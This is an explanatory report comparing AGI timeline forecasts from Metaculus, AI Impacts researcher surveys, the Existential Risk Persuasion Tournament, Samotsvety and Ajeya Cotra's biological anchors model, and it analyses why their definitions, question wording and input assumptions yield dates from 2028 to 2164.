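# Metaculus AGI forecasts compared with expert surveys, superforecaster tournaments and the biological anchors model

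## What did each source ask, and what date did it give?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across many fields. Several companies are trying to build one, and researchers and forecasters have tried for about a decade to estimate when someone will succeed. One of the most quoted dates comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Others come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers; the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022; Samotsvety, a small team of highly ranked forecasters; and Ajeya Cotra's model-based report from 2020.

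In late 2022, Metaculus users expected one version of AGI by 2028, while AI researchers gave 2060 or 2164, depending on how the question was worded. No two of these groups forecast exactly the same event, and they combined individual opinions into a single date in different ways.

### The two Metaculus questions

Two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, started Metaculus, and anyone with an account can forecast there. According to the site's user guide, forecasters answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates. They build the curve from up to five bell-shaped components and choose how much weight each one gets. The site combines these curves into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The headline date is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.

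A few extreme forecasts barely move a median, and giving recent forecasts more weight lets it shift when many users change their minds. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default and hides the prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. Forecasters receive their scores when the question resolves, which could take a long time for a question about AGI.

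The easier of the site's two main AGI questions, number 3479, dates from 18 January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, invited forecasts of the first "weakly general" system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of this weak question. A single system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell which is which, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
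- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

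The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks. The system must also be "unified", meaning for instance that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This rules out a combination of four specialist programs. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could pass settles the question. If people dispute the claim, the author and two AI experts vote on it.

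Question 5121, the strong question, concerns the first "general AI system" and is a good deal harder. The prediction market Manifold runs a copy of it, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets out these tests:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio files allowed, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine;
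- given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers many fields of expertise;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only the first answer to each.

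This question requires a system to match what "at least some humans" can do. The unity condition and the routes to resolution are much the same as in the weak question. The model car requirement matters a lot, because someone who expects excellent chatbots soon but clumsy robots for another twenty years has to give a late date here but can give an early one on the weak question.

Metaculus has also edited the criteria, so medians from different years strictly refer to slightly different events. A February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps the 90% average but drops the 75% minimum for every subject. The change probably had little effect on the forecasts, because the robot and the two-hour conversation look much harder to achieve than the minimum exam scores.

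On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, the weak question had a median of 2028 and the strong question one of 2040, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. So users of the same website, on the same day, gave dates twelve years apart depending on which list of tests they had in front of them. A statement that "Metaculus predicts AGI by" some year is incomplete without the question number. (On the live page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the strong median stood at April 2030 in early December 2026.)

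### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers. Its first survey, in 2016, drew 352 responses from authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the next two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the summer of 2022, they contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences the year before, and 738 responded (17%). In October 2023, they added four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*), offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). Adding venues seems not to have distorted the comparison, as the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

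The surveys had two milestones for general human-level performance. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to exclude tasks that inherently call for a human, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody had adopted it. They were also asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

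The other milestone was full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that is true of every occupation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an existing job likely to be among the last automated. Each person saw only part of the questionnaire, so the 2023 dates come from fewer people than the headline figure, with 1,714 answering for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

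Nobody gave just one date. Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, while others gave probabilities for three fixed horizons. (This choice alone shifted the answers, by a lot.) Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. A gamma distribution is a standard curve for waiting times, starting at zero and trailing off slowly to the right. Write F_i(t) for the fitted probability, for respondent i, that the milestone arrives within t years. With n respondents, the pooled forecast is the plain average of the curves:

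F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

Because this method averages probabilities rather than years, very late answers push the pooled date back, but not to absurd lengths. In 2023 the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, so a respondent who wrote it adds almost nothing to the average probability at any date of interest. If two respondents in ten answered that way, the other eight would need to average 62.5% for the pool to reach 50%.

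The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys took place over about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 50% date for FAOL first moved later, from 2136 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116.

The 2023 dates for the two milestones are 69 years apart, a gap Grace and colleagues call surprising. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or close to it. The researchers do not know the reason for the gap, though the wording of the questions may explain it. The two questions look nearly the same, so citing only 2047 as the view of AI researchers leaves out their much later answer.

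### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a measured record of predicting anything, so the XPT brought subject experts together with superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments. It ran from June to October 2022. Some of the superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study, and others had done well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The organisers recruited the experts through advertising and outreach to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, but were not a representative sample of any of these fields.

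The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reverses the numbers. Williams must be right, because Grace and colleagues cite answers from 88 superforecasters to one tournament question, on human extinction caused by AI, and Hadshar counts only 80.

The organisers wanted arguments as well as numbers, and the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described teams that would write explanations good enough to change other people's minds. The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts, and the organisers encouraged them to give written reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed their numbers and settled on a team forecast. Each team also wrote a wiki page with the best case for its median, the case for plausible higher and lower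 figures, and the main points of disagreement. Good rationales could win prizes. The published results are medians of the forecasts from the last stage, after this discussion.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because organisers usually wait for the outcome before rewarding forecasters, and that doesn't work for an event that may be forty years off. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had named slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly. The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. A participant who believes the others are careful and well informed can best predict their answer by honestly estimating the truth. The organisers can score everyone as soon as the answers are in. The method cannot penalise a mistake that the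 whole group shares, since a forecaster who expects the mistake does best by repeating it.

Of the 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts in the tournament, the one closest to Metaculus concerned the date of "advanced AI". It called for one unified system with four abilities:

- reliably passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test;
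- high competency in answering questions across diverse fields;
- high competency on the interview-level APPS problems;
- learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

That is roughly the strong question without the robot, plus the Atari game from the weak question. Hadshar places its difficulty between that of the weak and strong questions.

The median superforecaster date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts gave 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. These figures come from only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group had much effect on the other's views during the tournament, despite months of argument. On this question, the spread of the superforecasters' medians narrowed by 38%, while that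 of the AI experts widened by 35%.

Participants could also forecast when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his writing on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, so the probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2100. The median forecasts of the five AI experts who answered were 9%, 46% and 87% for the same years.

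On 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' date was 2060 and the strong Metaculus median was 2040. The superforecasters gave the later date even though their list of tests was easier, as it didn't include building a model car. If anything, the difference in definitions makes the disagreement between the two groups look smaller than it is.

Samotsvety's forecasters also have strong records, and their dates were much closer to Metaculus's. Eight of them met on 21 January 2023 at the request of Epoch, a research group preparing a review of AI timelines. Samotsvety (2023) took its definition of AGI from a different Metaculus question. AGI arrives when somebody develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and may consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human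 than at least a third of the human participants. The group knew that judges might still be able to identify a machine long after it had become enormously capable, so it told its members to read the definition "in spirit".

Each forecaster gave probabilities for three years and years for three probabilities, and the group took simple means. These came to 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with a 50% date of 2041. The individual 50% dates ran from 2034 to 2060. With only eight people the method of pooling shows in the result: the two latest answers, 2050 and 2060, pull the mean up, and a median of the same eight dates would have been 2038. (Grace and colleagues list Samotsvety's date as 2043, but the group's own figure is 2041.)

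This date accounts for the risk of disaster, unlike the HLMI date. Two of the eight could not name a year by which AGI was 90% likely, because they thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that a catastrophe would permanently prevent it. The group also noted that its figure for 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan.

In 2022, Samotsvety had published an estimate of a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by late 2042. The forecasters later described that estimate as "a bit lower" than their new one, which understates the change, because they now gave nearly the same probability of AGI by 2030. They said they had changed their forecast because they had spent more time on the arguments, used the latest AI systems themselves, and thought through progress year by year, where some had earlier relied on statistical rules of thumb. They also noted that their track record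 comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months.

### The dates side by side

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated when enough computing power to train transformative AI (TAI) would become affordable. TAI is software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and it need not be able to do every human task. She put the 50% date at about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Both dates are one person's judgement and refer to a different event from the other forecasts.

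The Metaculus counts in the table are running totals from later copies of the two pages, so the number of people forecasting in October 2022 was certainly smaller. The 2016 and 2022 survey counts include everyone who responded, but fewer people answered each question.

| Source | Forecast date | What was to arrive | Forecasters | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 352 in the whole survey | 2061 |
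| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | FAOL: machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 352 in the whole survey | 2136 |
| Cotra | 2020 | TAI: impact at least equal to the Industrial Revolution | 1 | about 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 738 in the whole survey | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | June–August 2022 | FAOL | 738 in the whole survey | 2164 |
| Cotra | 2022 | TAI | 1 | about 2040 |
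| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | Four tests, no robotics | about 1,700 by October 2025 | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | 31 October 2022 | Four harder tests, including robotic assembly | about 1,900 by December 2026 | about 2040 |
| XPT superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI": four tests, no robotics | 32–34 | 2060 |
| XPT AI experts | 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 9 | 2046 |
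| Samotsvety | 21 January 2023 | Passing an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with expert help | 8 | 2041 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI | 1,714 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | FAOL | 774 | 2116 |

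## How does Cotra's biological anchors model reach its date, and what changes when superforecasters supply the inputs?

The Metaculus users, survey respondents and tournament forecasters could use any method to reach their dates, but Cotra (2020) calculated hers in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her date for TAI depends on how much computation it takes to train a transformative model and how quickly that computation becomes affordable, and anyone can change one assumption to see how far the date moves.

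Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. For scale, the 2019 training run that used the most computation took about 10²³ FLOP and produced AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft.

### The computation needed

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation training a generally intelligent AI would take. Because it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, she made six estimates, called anchors.

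Two of the anchors count computation directly. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for instance, trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm, that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment, and that evolution took 10¹⁶ seconds to get from the first neurons to humans. This comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

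The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is how much computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at around 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the model's number of parameters, or adjustable values. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than P because α is about 0.8.

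H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas one learning whole new skills might need months of experience per example. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and made separate neural network anchors for short, medium and long horizons, each with around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The genome anchor also has a long horizon but only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

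The weights below are Cotra's, and the middle estimates come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. (That summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

| Anchor | Basis | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds per example | 10³² | 20% |
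| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

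Each anchor is a wide probability curve. Cotra removed the part of every curve below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, because some company would probably have built a transformative model already if so little computation were enough. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability as a result.

Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough, but could see how someone else might put the chance at a third.

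### From computation to a date

Three trends, all starting in 2025, make the training run affordable. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor and up to a limit. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, then grows with that economy at 3% a year.

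The probability that the computation is affordable by year y is a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(y) = Σ wᵢ × Pr[Rᵢ / Aᵢ(y) ≤ D(y) × S(y)]

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, Rᵢ is the computation it requires with 2020 algorithms, and Aᵢ(y) is the factor by which better algorithms have cut that requirement. D(y) is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and S(y) is how many dollars a developer will spend.

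In 2050, for example, a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because Cotra assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 and the price halves ten times in between. The cap holds spending to about $500 billion, though it would have passed $5 trillion if it had kept doubling. The developer can therefore buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years, the requirement falls about 320-fold by 2050, so the developer can do what would have taken roughly 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

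This is well above the middle estimates for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together carry 35% of the weight. It is also a little above the middle estimate for the medium-horizon anchor, so slightly more than half of that anchor's 30% counts. The long-horizon estimate is still more than 100 times too expensive. Adding the weights that count gives a rough total of just over 50%. Cotra's full calculation came to about 46% because it used each anchor's whole probability curve, including the chance that the lower anchors need far more compute than their middle estimates.

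The resulting probability was about 8% by 2030 and about 78% by 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

These are probabilities that someone can afford the computation, and Cotra thought they differed from the probability of TAI in some periods. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, because a developer with enough computation could still lack the datasets or have to finish safety testing and satisfy regulators. She thought that by about 2075 it would understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different way to build TAI. She was unsure which effect would be larger 10 to 50 years out, so she used the model's output unadjusted for those years.

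### Why Cotra moved to 2040

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her 2020 figure for 2036 had been 15%.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered her bar for TAI. She had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. For example, if the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made it ten times faster would cut that to one year.

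This also made shorter horizons more plausible. Cotra had leaned towards long ones because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, but a system that writes AI code might not need to. She gave significant weight to a new anchor based on scaling up language models to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 for her old short-horizon anchor.

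She also found that her 2020 estimate of the price of computation was too high, because it assumed an older chip, rental rates that large companies don't pay, and chips running at a third of their capacity when about half was achievable. Correcting all three cut the starting price nearly tenfold, equal to about eight years of the price decline in her model. Her other reasons were that profitable AI products would probably attract more research money than the old trends implied, that progress in deep learning had not stalled, and that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

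Cotra also saw a few reasons to expect TAI later, though she found them weaker. Companies had done less with language models commercially than she expected. The Chinchilla study also found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, which meant a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. Some readers objected that finding a more efficient way to train models is hardly a reason to expect TAI later. It is a reason only if the model's size is already fixed by comparison with a brain, as it was in Cotra's model.

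Other readers noticed that her probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending was growing quickly from a low base and would have to slow sometime in the 2040s or 2050s. She described forecasting timelines as "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and expected her numbers to keep changing.

### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

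The XPT asked its participants about the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the median superforecaster answers into Cotra's model. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ (raised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (for 2024) |
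| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million (for 2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years at first | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Everything else stayed at Cotra's values, including all the anchors and their weights. The chance that the computation is affordable fell to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Hadshar's two posts give different medians for this run, about 2080 and about 2090. The later date fits the probabilities better, because the run gives about 35% by 2070, and a straight line from there to 61% in 2100 crosses 50% around 2087. The median was about 2065 with inputs from the fast end of the superforecasters' range and after 2100 with inputs from the slow end.

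Spending accounts for most of the change. Repeating the 2050 calculation with the superforecasters' inputs gives a largest training run of about $275 million, some 1,800 times less than Cotra's $500 billion, while a dollar buys only about nine times less computation. Many superforecasters had estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had asked what a company would pay if it thought it could build a transformative model, and worked backwards.

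If everyone accepts Cotra's view of what TAI requires, the disagreement over these trends alone shifts the median by 30 to 40 years. The superforecasters never forecast that requirement, and Hadshar thinks they would be unlikely to accept the model's assumptions.

In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070, roughly a ninth of the probability the model produces with superforecasters' inputs. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, so some superforecasters may have expected very capable AI without such growth (they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070). Slower hardware progress and lower spending by developers can't explain the remaining gap, because the model already includes both.

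### What happened to the inputs

The superforecasters' numbers for 2024 soon proved too low. By 2023, according to Epoch estimates that Hadshar cites, a dollar bought more computation than the top of their 90% interval, and a training run had cost more than $35 million. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was then still more than ten times the highest known cost. In 2022 she had become more doubtful that anyone would spend that much by 2025.

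*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, compares Cotra's forecasts with later data. It draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch's figures with a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was 3.0.

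Physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. "Effective" computation, which multiplies this growth by the gain from better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold. If algorithms had improved only as fast as expected, effective computation would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, much closer to the forecast.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because researchers have more left to improve on hard problems. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years equals an improvement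 of about 1.5-fold a year. That was closer to the measured rate than Cotra's estimate, but still only half of it, and their question was also about image classification.

This doesn't settle the trends to 2050 or 2100. Spending can't keep multiplying every year for decades, and Cotra's model assumes its growth will slow. But developers had already passed the starting level of the superforecasters' path before that forecast came due, so spending would have to grow even more slowly than the superforecasters expected, or fall, to return to that path.

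Correcting the inputs makes the date much earlier. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Unlike Cotra's 2020 version, that model also lets AI speed up AI research, so 2030 isn't quite a corrected version of her date. A similar model from Epoch replaces the brain comparisons with scaling laws, the measured relationships between computation and performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 with that model's default inputs, which extend past trends.

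The anchors are harder to check. Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. This seems to confuse the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience a model needs per training example. A model trained on very short examples might still learn to do long tasks. The choice of anchors may not affect the date much, though, because the ones that require the least and the most compute roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the result.

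A more damaging criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that Cotra had entered single values for trends she was very unsure about. As a result, her curve assigned less than a 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now give. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra's own timelines are "probably even shorter now" than in 2022, but the most recent date it has from her is still 2040.

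## Why do the sources disagree?

Readers can easily see which assumptions in Cotra's biological anchors model change its forecast date. The other forecasts are mostly people's judgements, so readers have to infer from the numbers why they differ. The forecasters may have had different events in mind, answered differently worded questions, answered before or after important news, or interpreted the same evidence differently.

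### Different definitions

The XPT's superforecasters forecast several versions of AGI, so their answers are a good test of how much the definition matters. Besides the tournament questions, 78 of them answered a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and used the 15% growth definition of TAI. The medians below come from Hadshar.

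| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" (four tests) | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
| AGI (follow-up survey) | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| TAI (follow-up survey) | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

A straight line between the superforecasters' two Bostrom figures gives about 42% by 2070. Their probability by 2070 is therefore over 50%, about 42%, 13% or 3.8%, depending on the event. The superforecasters who answered the survey had given almost the same tournament forecasts as the whole group, so the survey didn't just attract the more sceptical ones.

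Some of this drop is reasonable. A system could pass four tests without being able to do every job, and it could do every job years before the economy grew by 15%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between the first system with a capability, its widespread use, and its effect on society. It notes that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Someone who expects a similar delay with AI can give an early date for AGI and a late one for TAI without contradiction.

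Some of the superforecasters' answers contradict each other. About 26% gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Their median probability of a year of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, when the figure for the later date should be at least as high. The organisers didn't reward accuracy in this survey, and participants didn't discuss their answers, so they probably gave these answers less thought than their tournament forecasts.

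Definitions can't explain why the superforecasters' date was so much later than Metaculus's, though. The XPT question left out the robot, and Samotsvety used only an adversarial Turing test, taken from another Metaculus question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a widely read review from a careers organisation, wrongly says that the XPT used "the same definition as Metaculus", and its summary table makes the same mistake about Samotsvety.

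The XPT question falls between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, so Metaculus users would presumably have given it a date between 2028 and 2040, 20 to 32 years before the superforecasters' 2060. The Atari game in the XPT question can't explain this gap, because the weak Metaculus question includes it too, though the strong one doesn't.

### Problems with the Metaculus tests

A Metaculus date is when a question resolves, which could be well after someone can build the system it describes. For example, the weak question's Turing test refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest that last used judges in 2018 and ended after 2019.

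*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post calls this the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weakness can keep asking about it. A very capable system also has to hide what it knows, because giving an answer few people know, such as the exact population of Norway, would reveal that it is a bot.

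Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 and resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question needn't end that way, because a credible statement from a developer can settle it without a contest, but a developer still has to care enough to make one. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion written when GPT-4 was current, one participant suggested that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when doing so would be worthwhile. Similarly, a top-100 Metaculus forecaster worried less in 2022 about whether an AI could pass within the decade than about whether anyone would run all the tests.

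Robotics can push back the forecast date for the strong question in the same way. In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. 80,000 Hours reports a median of 2033 for the strong question as of February 2026. The gap suggests that the robot and the other tests add about four years. However, only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, and they may not be typical of those who answered the strong question.

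On the other hand, 80,000 Hours also points out that none of the tests requires a system to carry out a long project or come up with a new scientific idea, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a forecasting site needs criteria it can check, which makes its target narrower and its dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. This probably explains part of the gap between Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys, since the surveys' target, HLMI, covers every task. It doesn't explain the gap between Metaculus and the XPT, whose target was just as narrow.

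### The wording of the question

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats, so its surveys measure the effect of wording directly. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (roughly 2040), while those who named probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two.

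This 17-year difference is nearly as large as the gap between Metaculus and the superforecasters, but question format can't have caused that gap. Forecasters in the XPT gave the years in which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of "advanced AI". That format produced earlier dates in the survey, yet the superforecasters still gave 2060. But format may have made their Bostrom forecasts later, because for those questions they gave probabilities for fixed years.

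The question format made almost no difference to Samotsvety's forecasts. A straight line between its probabilities for 2030 and 2050 reaches 50% in about 2042, a year later than the 50% date the group gave directly. Its members had thought about AGI for longer than most survey respondents, which may have made their answers more stable. But each member answered in both formats and could make the two answers agree, whereas AI Impacts compared answers from different people.

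The difference between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. Their 50% dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The 10% dates in 2023 were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues offer a few possible reasons:

- respondents may not see "every task" and "every occupation" as closely connected;
- only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption;
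- only the FAOL question came after others about particular occupations.

The assumption about disruption probably can't account for the 70-year difference. Even a 10% to 20% chance of permanent catastrophe, which two Samotsvety forecasters allowed for, would lower the whole curve somewhat but wouldn't normally move its midpoint by decades. A more promising explanation seems to be that thinking about surgeons and the last job to be automated brings specific obstacles to mind. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people still working as priests, although they were asked to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself.

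A simpler possibility is that many respondents had no settled opinion. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military. He thinks people make up an answer on the spot when they haven't considered a question, so small changes in wording have large effects. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, and had perhaps never tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

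A third estimate from the same survey supports this. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This makes the FAOL date look like the outlier, although respondents could be too optimistic about their own field.

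### Before and after ChatGPT

The XPT closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which gives a rough idea of how much the timing matters. If the superforecasters' date had moved by the same amount, it would have been 2047, still seven years later than the strong Metaculus median from before ChatGPT.

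This explanation may account for even less of the disagreement, because most of the follow-up survey took place after ChatGPT's release and the median superforecaster still gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070.

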